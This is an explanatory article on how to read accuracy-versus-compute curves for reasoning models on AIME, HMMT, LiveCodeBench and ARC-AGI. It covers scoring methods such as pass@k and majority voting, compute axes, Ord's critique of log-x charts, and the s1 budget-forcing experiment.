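# How to read accuracy-versus-compute curves for reasoning models on competition mathematics and coding benchmarks

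## What the two axes of these charts measure

An accuracy-versus-compute curve shows how well a language model does on a test at different amounts of computation. The vertical axis shows the score, usually the percentage of problems the model gets right. The horizontal axis shows a measure of the computation used to answer, such as the amount of text the model wrote, the number of tries it had or the cost. These charts matter most for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and whose scores depend on how much they write. AI companies publish them when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and methods. The tests are mostly mathematics and programming contests, whose answers a computer can check in seconds.

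Neither axis has a standard definition. "Accuracy" can mean the success rate of a single attempt or of the answer chosen by a vote among 64 attempts, and "compute" can refer to at least seven different quantities.

### What a reasoning model does

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation to produce, and all the earlier tokens are part of the input for the next. A model that must answer a hard problem immediately can therefore use only a few tokens' worth of computation. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can do more computation, and later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Researchers call the computation used to answer a problem test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train the model.

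A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write such working at length. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, describes the working as internal reasoning tokens that come before the response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to train such a model. For an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the prompt asked for working first and an answer second, each between its own markers. The training software generated 16 attempts at each question, scored each on its final answer and format, and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely. The working grew longer during training, although the score did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. These words mark places where the model rechecks a step or switches to another approach.

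### Why one model writes different amounts

Much of the variation in length comes from the problem. DeepSeek-R1, the finished model, writes fewer than 100 tokens when asked for 1+1. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model averaged 8,793 tokens, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, averaged 711 tokens on the same set. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that both reasoning and non-reasoning models write more on problems with lower success rates.

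Chance also plays a part, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, usually after adjusting them somewhat. Two attempts at the same problem can therefore diverge early, with one finding a short solution while the other uses thousands of tokens on an approach that fails. An attempt is one complete run at a problem, from prompt to final answer; papers also call it a sample or a rollout. Always taking the most likely token would remove the randomness, but DeepSeek found that this made long reasoning more repetitive and scores less stable, so it kept the random draw.

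OpenAI lets programmers choose a "reasoning effort" that can range from none through low, medium and high to max, depending on the model, and lower settings use fewer tokens. Anthropic's Claude models have a similar effort setting, which does not fix a number of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes it as soft guidance, under which the model may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning but reason at length about a multistep mathematics problem. Some recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject requests that set a thinking budget in tokens and accept only an effort level. For those models, a tester chooses the level and counts the tokens afterwards.

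A tester can also impose a token cap, the most tokens a model may write. DeepSeek capped its model at 32,768 tokens for each benchmark. A cap affects only attempts that would exceed it, which are often cut off before any answer appears. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, notes that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on harder questions but that nobody controlled how much it wrote on each one. Some curves come from experiments that forced a model to write to different lengths, and others from recording the lengths it produced on its own.

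### The three tests

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a three-hour, 15-question exam for strong high-school students in the United States, and part of the route to the national olympiad. The exam has two versions each year, and a name such as "AIME 2025" refers to the 30 problems from both. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so grading is simple and a blind guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right.

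HMMT is a tournament that students at Harvard and MIT run for high-school contestants. Charts for reasoning models use the February round. Its answers are short but not always integers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), from a project that runs models on recent contests, used 30 problems from February 2025. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the same project, used 33 from February 2026, excluding problems that called for a proof or a construction. Because an answer may be a fraction, a root or a list, two correct answers can look different, as 1/√2 and √2/2 do. The project's software turns each answer into a symbolic expression and tests whether it equals the official one. A language model also grades the answer, and people review the cases where the two results differ, which are fewer than 1% of the total.

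*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests programming with dated problems from the contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. The paper's version has 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024. The model receives a problem statement with a few sample inputs and outputs and has to write a program. To solve the problem, the program must pass every one of a set of tests the model has not seen, about 17 per problem on average. Since the grader compares outputs, the team left out problems that accept several different correct outputs. Where a website kept its tests private, the team used a language model to write small programs that generate test inputs. LiveCodeBench also includes other tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, but charts for reasoning models usually show the score for writing programs from scratch.

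Any of the three can stop being a good measure if the model was trained on the problems or close variants of them (contamination), or if the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish the best models (saturation).

### Four ways to score several attempts

Because chance affects every attempt, a model's score on 30 problems varies from one run to the next. Testers therefore collect several attempts at each problem and turn them into a percentage in one of four common ways. Suppose a model attempts one AIME problem five times and gets the correct answer three times.

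**avg@k** is the share of correct answers over k attempts per problem. In the example, avg@5 is 60%. It estimates pass@1, the expected score from a single attempt, and papers often report it under that name. DeepSeek's pass@1, for example, is an average over 64 attempts per problem on AIME and 8 on LiveCodeBench. Balunovic and colleagues average four attempts. *SOD* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models, averages 32 and labels the result "average@32". A larger k makes the estimate less noisy but does not raise or lower it on average.

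**pass@k** is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct. In the example pass@5 is 100%. The general formula takes two steps. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6 and k = 5 this comes to 99%, so all five attempts at such a problem would fail about once in a hundred times. The calculation depends on the attempts being independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states the assumption that every attempt is a separate draw from the model. An attempt that starts from the text of an earlier one does not satisfy it.

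The p in the formula also applies to a single problem, so it can't be replaced by the average score on a whole test. If a model always solves half the problems on a test and never solves the other half, its pass@1 and pass@5 are both 50%, but the formula with p = 0.5 would give a pass@5 of 97%.

Even on one problem nobody knows p exactly; a tester has only a count of successes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early programming model Codex, showed that putting the measured success rate into the formula gives a biased estimate. Their remedy is to generate n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would contain at least one success:

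pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For the five attempts above, with k = 2, only one of the ten possible pairs has two wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 90%. The simple formula with p = 0.6 gives 84%. The simple formula's estimate is too low on average, because an underestimate of p lowers the result by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The final score is the average of the pass@k estimates over all problems.

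**cons@k** is the score from submitting the most frequent answer among k attempts, a method also called majority voting or consensus. In the example, three of the five attempts give the correct answer, so cons@5 is 100%. If three attempts had instead given the same wrong number and two had been right, avg@5 would be 40%, pass@5 would still be 100% and cons@5 would be zero. Voting suits contests with short answers but is harder to apply to programs, because two correct programs seldom have the same text.

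**Best-of-n** is the score when a selector picks one of n attempts to submit. The selector may be a second model that grades the attempts or a set of tests run on each program. Chen and colleagues also tried picking the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability, which is roughly the one the model gave the highest probability. In the example, the best-of-5 score depends on the selector as well as the five attempts. It is 100% if the selector picks a correct attempt, 0% if it picks a wrong one, and 60% on average if it picks at random.

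Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the best of k attempts, picked by an oracle, which is a selector with advance information about which attempts are correct. A vote or an ordinary selector must choose from the same k attempts without that information, so its score can equal pass@k but never exceed it.

The letter k means different things in these names. The 64 attempts in avg@64 serve only to measure the model, so a user needs just one attempt to get that level of accuracy. In cons@64 the attempts are part of the method, and a user has to run all 64 to get a single answer.

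### What the horizontal axis may count

The same five attempts can appear at very different places on a compute axis, depending on what the axis measures. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem, which run to 6,000, 7,000, 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tokens under a cap of 32,768 tokens per attempt, and a vote among them decides the answer. The model uses one billion parameters for each token, writes 100 tokens a second and costs $2 per million tokens.

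| Axis | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap | The most one attempt may write, whether or not it writes that much | 32,768 |
| Tokens used per attempt | The average length of the attempts as written | 8,000 |
| Total generated tokens | Everything written for the problem, over all attempts and stages | 40,000 |
| Number of attempts | Complete runs, whatever their length | 5 |
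| Arithmetic operations | The work of the processors, which depends on the model's size as well as its tokens | about 80 trillion |
| Dollars | Tokens multiplied by the seller's price | 8 cents |
| Elapsed time | The wait from question to answer, which depends on the hardware and on whether attempts run side by side | 100 seconds side by side, 400 in sequence |

*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) uses token caps as an axis, testing two models on AIME problems at 32 budgets, from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. Total generated tokens are harder to count when a method works in stages. In *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) describe a method that generates several candidate solutions in parallel, each with its own length limit, and feeds the last part of some of them into another round. The limit on one candidate is then only a small part of the total.

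The figure for arithmetic uses a common rule of thumb of about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter per token. Active parameters are the model weights used to produce a token, and in some designs they are a small part of the whole. ZAYA1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active, and DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, 37 billion of them active. By this rule, a token from DeepSeek-R1 takes roughly fifty times as much arithmetic as a token from ZAYA1-8B, though each adds the same amount on an axis of tokens. The rule leaves out the extra arithmetic needed as a text gets longer, since the calculation for each new token uses all the earlier ones.

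Dollar axes differ in how much work they cover. Balunovic and colleagues give the cost of running a model once through a whole competition, while *Beyond Benchmarks* gives the average cost of one problem. A run through the 30 AIME problems that appears as $3 on the first scale appears as 10 cents on the second. Prices can also change while the model and its tokens stay the same. Even at a fixed price, a busy server or a slower chip can increase elapsed time.

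## OpenAI's o1 chart: a straight line on a logarithmic axis

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of the company's first reasoning model, o1, opens with two scatter plots. Both show o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME, the left one against training compute and the right one against test-time compute. In the right-hand plot, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to roughly 80% in a nearly straight line.

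Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so moving the same distance along either one always multiplies compute by the same factor. Neither axis has numbers, so a reader cannot tell how many tokens or dollars any dot represents. The post also doesn't explain how OpenAI varied the amount of compute the model used.

A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis means that accuracy = a + b × log(compute), where a and b are constants. Suppose a model scores 20% at $1 a problem and gains 20 points with every tenfold increase. It then reaches 40% at $10, 60% at $100 and 80% at $1,000. The first step costs an extra $9 and the last an extra $900. Each extra point raises the cost by about 12%. On an ordinary axis from $0 to $1,000, the same curve would reach 60% in the first tenth of the width and gain only 20 more points over the rest.

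ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, tested early versions of o1 within a day of their release. Its *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) argues that when compute can vary, a benchmark score is objective only if it is reported with the compute used. On 400 public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21%, but o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude took 0.3. OpenAI's headline score for o1 on AIME 2024 comes from the highest compute setting. It was 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring model chose among 1,000.

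### Why repeated attempts produce a straight line

Repeated attempts alone can produce a line like o1's. If a model solves four problems with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.005 and 0.0005 per attempt, its chance of solving each at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of the four chances follows a roughly straight line from k = 1 to k = 1,000 when k is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

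| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| Average (pass@k) | 14% | 36% | 61% | 85% | 99.8% |

Each row roughly repeats the one above it, one column later. When p is small, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which depends only on the product of p and k, so a problem with a tenth of the chance of being solved per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same success rate. Every tenfold increase in attempts therefore moves about one more problem from mostly failed to mostly solved. The average rises by 22 to 25 points at each of the first three steps but only 15 at the last, because no harder problem remains to add to the gain. Over a wide enough range, the curve is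 a stretched S with a nearly straight middle.

The curve is straight because the problems vary in difficulty. If all four had a 0.05 chance of being solved, the average would go from 5% to 40% to 99% in two steps. The slope depends on the mix of problems in the test as well as on the model, so slopes from different tests are not comparable.

The top of the curve depends on the hardest problems. On any one problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the share of a benchmark left unsolved often shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They checked both patterns on the Pythia family of small models with 128 problems from MATH, an older collection of contest mathematics. They then proved that the slow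 pattern appears if, and under mild assumptions only if, the test has enough problems with a success chance close to zero. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts halve the share of unsolved problems, so successive tenfold increases might raise a score from 60% to 80%, 90% and 95%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law and assumes a perfect verifier.

### The perfect checker behind pass@k

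*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured these curves by running models on mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times per problem and recording pass@k, which the paper calls coverage. Many of the curves were nearly straight on a logarithmic axis over several tenfold increases in attempts. On MATH, coverage for Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, all eight Pythia models still scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem.

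The S-curves for models from the same family had similar slopes but different horizontal positions. In terms of the table above, moving to a stronger model in a family is roughly like multiplying every small chance by the same factor. Because larger models use more compute, the team also plotted coverage against arithmetic operations for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. For the same number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter model always beat the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH, while the larger model was almost always ahead on CodeContests.

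Reaching these scores in practice requires a way to recognise the correct attempt. For the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tried choosing answers without the answer key, by majority voting, by having a second model score the answers, and by combining the two. The largest gain from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but will hardly ever win a vote.

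On AIME the assumption can produce absurd results. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1,000 of about 63%. The score alone does not show whether correct answers came from guessing or from sound reasoning. *Large Language Monkeys* also checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to grade-school problems and found over 90% of it sound, so guessing does not seem to explain the paper's curves, at least on easy problems.

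Software can check a program by running it on tests, although the tests are imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Access to the tests can still raise scores substantially. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points when software chose the 50 from a larger pool, and would have averaged 156 with random choices. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without any prior selection, because the contest's own tests identified the successful programs.

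### Ord's case against the chart

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, compared o1's chart with those of Brown and colleagues. He calls a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one a log-x chart, and he thinks people misread it. Most readers know logarithmic scales from charts such as the one for Moore's law, where the vertical axis is logarithmic and a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip grows exponentially. On a log-x chart like o1's, a straight line means that the compute required grows exponentially as accuracy rises. The compute required often grows this way when someone tries the most basic approach to a problem over and over.

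Between about 20% and 80%, o1's line and the repeated-sampling curves look much the same. Ord concludes that the shape cannot show whether o1 does better than brute force. He guesses that it does, since OpenAI took so long to develop it, but finds little published evidence of how much better. ARC Prize noticed the same resemblance in September 2024. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and tested them on the puzzle's worked examples. He reached 43%, and his accuracy also rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of programs. In a later essay, Ord plotted data from the research group Epoch AI for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the hardest MATH problems, with real token counts on the axis, and found another straight line.

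Ord is right about the shape, but the vertical axes differ in a way that favours o1. OpenAI plotted pass@1, which scores a single answer chosen without an answer key. The brute-force curves used the key to pick out correct attempts. Without it, methods for choosing among attempts on MATH stopped improving at around 100 attempts, while o1's single-attempt accuracy on AIME kept rising with compute. The models and problems are too different to compare the numbers directly. Still, the size of o1's climb suggests that it can often tell a good line of reasoning from a bad one, an ability that repeated sampling alone does not provide.

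Ord separates three ways in which a new curve can beat an old one on the same chart. First, it can shift to the left, so that each score takes a fixed fraction of the compute it took before. In the four-problem example, raising the chance of success by the same factor on every problem has this effect, except on the easiest problems. Second, the curve can become steeper, which happens when hard problems gain more than easy ones. If the score rises 40 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 20, going from 20% to 80% takes about 32 times as much compute instead of 1,000 times. Ord's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice and can halve the exponent in the amount of computation needed. Third, the curve can level off at a higher score, say 80% instead of 40%, because the model now has some chance on problems that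 were out of its reach.

Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher ceiling much more valuable than a shift to the left. Such a shift cuts an exponential compute requirement by a constant factor, which he writes is not usually regarded as great progress.

### o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI

Ord's main example is a chart from December 2024, when ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's next model, o3. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The best o1 score on the chart was 32%.

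Ord objected that the two models had never run with the same amount of compute. The smaller o3 run used more than ten times the compute of the smallest o1 run, and the larger one more than 1,000 times. A reader therefore cannot tell whether o3 has a better curve than o1 or whether o1 would have reached similar scores with as much compute. Readers can compare scores at equal compute only where the curves overlap on the horizontal axis. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles, which made the comparison harder still.

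ARC Prize's token counts show that the extra compute on the chart went into more attempts of about the same length. The smaller run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 puzzles and the larger one 5.7 billion, but both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt. Ord (2025) estimates that o3 wrote some 43 million words per puzzle in the larger run, about as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The costs on the axis were also estimates, because the preview had no price. ARC Prize assumed one and has since changed it twice. Simon Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded the original figure of $6,677 for six attempts at each of the 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, which was ten times as high, and in December 2025 to the price of o3-pro. The table applies each price to the tokens from the 100-puzzle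 test.

| Estimate from | Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The model, its answers and its token counts were the same throughout. One row of ARC Prize's results still appears to use the $600 price. It lists $167 per puzzle for six attempts on the public set, compared with $26 on the private set, even though the public puzzles took fewer tokens each.

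These revisions affected judgments of the model. In April 2025, when o3 was listed at $200 a puzzle, Ord wrote that it was barely above the o1 trend and that its training on ARC-AGI puzzles could easily explain the difference. The current figure of $27 puts the point back near its original position, where he had thought o3 probably had a better curve than o1. He was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that clearly broke the o1 trend with about a thousandth of the compute.

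The publicly released o3 provided better evidence. It was a different model from the preview, and OpenAI said it had not been trained directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. Typical systems that write a single chain of reasoning had clustered around a ceiling of 30%. The released o3 seems to have a higher ceiling, which is the kind of progress Ord asked for, though it probably had some indirect exposure to the public puzzles.

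At high effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept that result off its leaderboard because earlier answers were more accurate than later ones and the missing puzzles tended to be harder. Plotting the 82% would have made the curve look much steeper than it was.

### The five-year forecast

Ord also estimated when the larger o3 run would become affordable. He put its cost at about $3,000 a puzzle, against $3 for a person (ARC Prize puts the human cost nearer $5). Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, while compute became 1.4 times cheaper. Together these would reduce the cost by a factor of about four a year, or about 1,000 over five years. Ord warned that the estimates were based on training and might not carry over to test-time compute. His best guess was that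 AI would beat o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years.

The cost per puzzle fell much faster than fourfold a year. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November 2025 at 49 cents a puzzle, about 54 times cheaper than the six-attempt o3 run at its current listing. A month later, ARC Prize announced in a statement quoted by Willison that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, roughly 390 times cheaper than the larger o3 run. At the fourfold rate, a fall of that size would have taken more than four years, but it took one. By July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* was describing a model that scored over 90% at a negligible cost per puzzle. If "negligible" means less than about $4.50, the thousandfold fall took around a year and a half.

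The factor of 390 overstates how much models improved in general because, as Ord's argument implies, gaining a few points near the top of an S-curve takes a lot of compute. The o3 preview needed about 170 times the compute to go from 75.7% to 87.5%, so a new model that scored 12 points higher with the same six attempts would look about 170 times cheaper at 87.5%. The 54-fold fall at 75% is a fairer figure, and it is still more than ten times what Ord's rate predicts for a year. Some of that fall may be specific to ARC-AGI, a well-known public test that developers had good reason to prepare for.

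The speed of the fall also weakens Ord's view that shifts to the left matter little. Computer scientists give constant factors little weight because problems can grow without limit, so exponential growth eventually outweighs any fixed saving. But a benchmark score can't exceed 100%. On the invented curve at the start of this section, which gains 20 points per tenfold increase, a 390-fold saving is worth about 52 points at a fixed budget, more than half the benchmark's range. Even Ord's fourfold annual fall would add about 12 points a year with no change in slope.

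However, lower prices cannot raise a model's score above its ceiling, so Ord's distinction remains useful. If a curve levels off at 40%, no discount will bring the model to 80%. A benchmark score also doesn't capture everything an expensive run might be worth. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests that logarithmic returns may matter little if a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot.

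Ord asked developers to plot each model at several levels of compute, next to curves for brute force and for people, or at least to let the curves of old and new models overlap. ARC Prize's public charts now do part of this. According to the notes to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a line joins each reasoning model's results at different effort levels, and these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. The leaderboard leaves out any system that cost $10,000 or more to run, which at current prices excludes the 1,024-attempt version of o3.

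## The s1 experiment: changing how long one model thinks

OpenAI did not explain how it varied o1's test-time compute. Four months after the o1 chart, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a simple method of their own in *s1*, along with their model, data and code. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. The resulting model, s1-32B, writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then its answer. The team's method, budget forcing, controls when that marker appears.

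### How budget forcing works

To shorten the reasoning, the software counts tokens as the model writes and, when the count reaches a limit, inserts the end marker followed by "Final Answer:". The model then gives the best answer it has so far.

To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the end marker when the model tries to write it and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues, often by rechecking its work. In the paper's example, s1-32B counts the r's in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and corrects its answer to three.

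For the AIME 2024 curve, the team ran the same model on the 30 problems at several settings and plotted the share of correct answers against the average number of reasoning tokens the model wrote, on a logarithmic axis. The points on the left come from limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. For the three on the right, the software blocked the end marker two, four and six times. The last point is at 57% accuracy and an average of 7,320 tokens.

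### Two problems out of 30

s1-32B scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when left to stop by itself and 56.7% with budget forcing. That is 15 and 17 problems out of 30, a difference well within the margin of error for such a small test. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker twice and adding "Wait" gained one problem, while adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing gained none. On larger tests, budget forcing added two correct answers on a set of 500 contest mathematics problems and six on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

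According to the paper's summary, s1-32B beats o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. That percentage is relative to o1-preview's score. On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%, a difference of about 12 percentage points.

Muennighoff and colleagues found that the curve flattened after six blocked markers. Blocking too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and the reasoning must also fit within the model's context window. They note that their curves cover a wide range of scores partly because shortening the reasoning works so predictably. But the left side of the curve shows only that the model does worse when someone cuts its reasoning short. The evidence that it gains from thinking longer than it chose to is the two extra problems.

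The paper also argues that longer reasoning works better than majority voting, because votes among up to 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct never matched s1-32B. That comparison is unfair to voting, since the voting model had not trained on the 1,000 examples. When the team ran s1-32B with a method that explores several lines of reasoning at once and uses a second model to score them, results improved faster than with longer reasoning alone, but the chart's axis leaves out the second model's computation.

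Later studies give mixed evidence on both halves of budget forcing. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, followed the word "Wait" through one reasoning trace. Two early uses led to helpful corrections, but two later ones were wasteful, and after one of them the model spent 700 tokens doubting a step it had already confirmed. Budget forcing always adds "Wait" late, when the model is ready to stop. However, this was a single trace, and the model had written each "Wait" unprompted.

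*Budget Internalization* (2026) tested the half of the method that shortens thinking, comparing forced answers with ordinary output under the same total token limit. At one setting on GPQA, forcing an answer raised the score of the small model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B by 21.9 points with almost no change in average length. Gemma4-E2B, also a small model, lost 3 points, and its average output rose from 1,640 to 2,880 tokens.

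### Cutting answers off, setting the effort, sorting by length

Budget forcing intervenes while the model is writing. A tester can also get different lengths from one model by choosing among the effort settings its developer trained it to follow, or by letting it finish and sorting the answers by length. All three methods produce a chart of accuracy against tokens, but the charts measure different things.

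Cutting an answer off shows what the model has worked out partway through a longer solution. A model trained to be brief can instead write a shorter solution from the start. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It scored 30% under a cap of 8,192 tokens and 10% under a cap of 2,048. A version trained to write less averaged 2,253 tokens and scored 33%, so it solved about three times as many problems as the original did when cut off at a similar length. The original's 30% is probably too low, because it averaged 7,683 tokens and so must often have hit the larger cap.

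Instructions in the prompt are a poor substitute for such training. When Muennighoff and colleagues told s1-32B how many tokens it could use, it stayed within the limit in only 40% of runs, because it could not count tokens reliably. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps.

Effort settings work better, but one setting can give very different lengths on different problems, so a point labelled "high" has no fixed place on a token axis. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of questions about diagrams, measured how many tokens Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used at three settings. The average ranged across problem types from 1,100 to 8,900 tokens at low effort, from 1,600 to 15,100 at medium and from 3,400 to 31,700 at high.

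Harder problems draw longer answers, so sorting finished answers by length does not produce a budget curve. Suppose a model solves 90% of the easy problems on a test, using about 3,000 tokens on each, and 30% of the hard ones, using about 15,000. A chart of accuracy by length then falls from 90% to 30% because the longer answers are to harder problems, even if the extra tokens did no harm. With only 3,000 tokens, the model might have solved none of the hard problems.

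Real data follow this pattern. At low effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1,100 to 1,400 tokens on two computationally simple classes of diagram problem and 5,200 to 6,100 on two harder ones. The gap was slightly wider among correct answers alone, so long failed attempts do not explain it. Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 to −0.74 between answer length and correctness.

Using the same problems at every point does not solve the difficulty. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled s1-32B's answers to AIME 2024 problems until every answer was under a chosen length, which took an average of 655 tries per answer at the tightest limit. Accuracy fell as they allowed longer answers. When they read attempts at one problem, the short one had gone straight to the right approach, while the longer one had backtracked a lot. Length partly reflected how well an attempt was going. So for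 the same model and the same 30 problems, accuracy rose with length when the team controlled the length, but fell when they selected answers by length.

### Token caps and the tokens models use

A chart with token caps on its horizontal axis can greatly overstate how much computation took place. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested models on questions from ten multiple-choice datasets, with a reasoning budget of 1,024 tokens at the low setting and 8,192 at medium, and a separate allowance for the answer. At medium, the models used between 7% and 20% of their reasoning budget, from an average of 590 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 1,611 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The medium budget was eight times the low one, but the models used only 342 to 788 more tokens per question, and accuracy rose by 0.48 to 2.10 points.

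Increasing the thinking budget eightfold raised accuracy by two points at most, but the experiment did not test the effect of eight times as much thinking, because the models did not do that much more. GPT-5.4 showed a larger gain of 12.7 points between no reasoning and the medium setting. The "no reasoning" label can be misleading, though, since GPT-5 still reasoned on 18% of questions when Preet and colleagues requested none.

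Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, shows the same gap between the cap and actual use on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. The experiment used Qwen3-8B and changed only the cap.

| Token cap | Accuracy | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 51.6% | 235 |
| 512 | 92.0% | 286 |
| 1,024 | 93.3% | 290 |
| 2,048 | 93.3% | 291 |
| 4,096 | 93.2% | 293 |

The token cap rose 16-fold, but average token use rose by only a quarter. Plotted against the cap, accuracy climbs steeply and then stays flat over a long range. Plotted against tokens used, it rises almost vertically between 235 and 293 tokens. In a companion run, the 256-token cap cut off 59% of the answers and the 1,024-token cap cut off 0.2%. The model could already solve most of these problems, and the larger cap let it finish, so neither plot shows that 55 more tokens of thought raise accuracy by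 42 points.

Once a cap is well above a model's usual response length, raising it changes little. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) collected 45,000 responses from three models under a cap of 65,536 tokens, and only 31 reached it. Of those, 25 ended in exact repetition, so a higher cap would probably not have helped them.

### How cut-off answers affect a score

Most testers count a cut-off answer as wrong unless the right answer already appears in it. When the token cap is below the usual length of a model's answers, the accuracy curve therefore shows mainly how many answers fit. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) examined this effect in an auction task, where small reasoning models listed the expected profit of each possible bid before choosing one. In cases where the list was unfinished at 512 tokens but complete by 768, some of the models chose correctly 84% to 89% of the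 time once the list was complete. One of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 22 points lower when it was also told to end by listing each option's expected profit and then answer, largely because its lists grew longer and no longer fitted under the cap.

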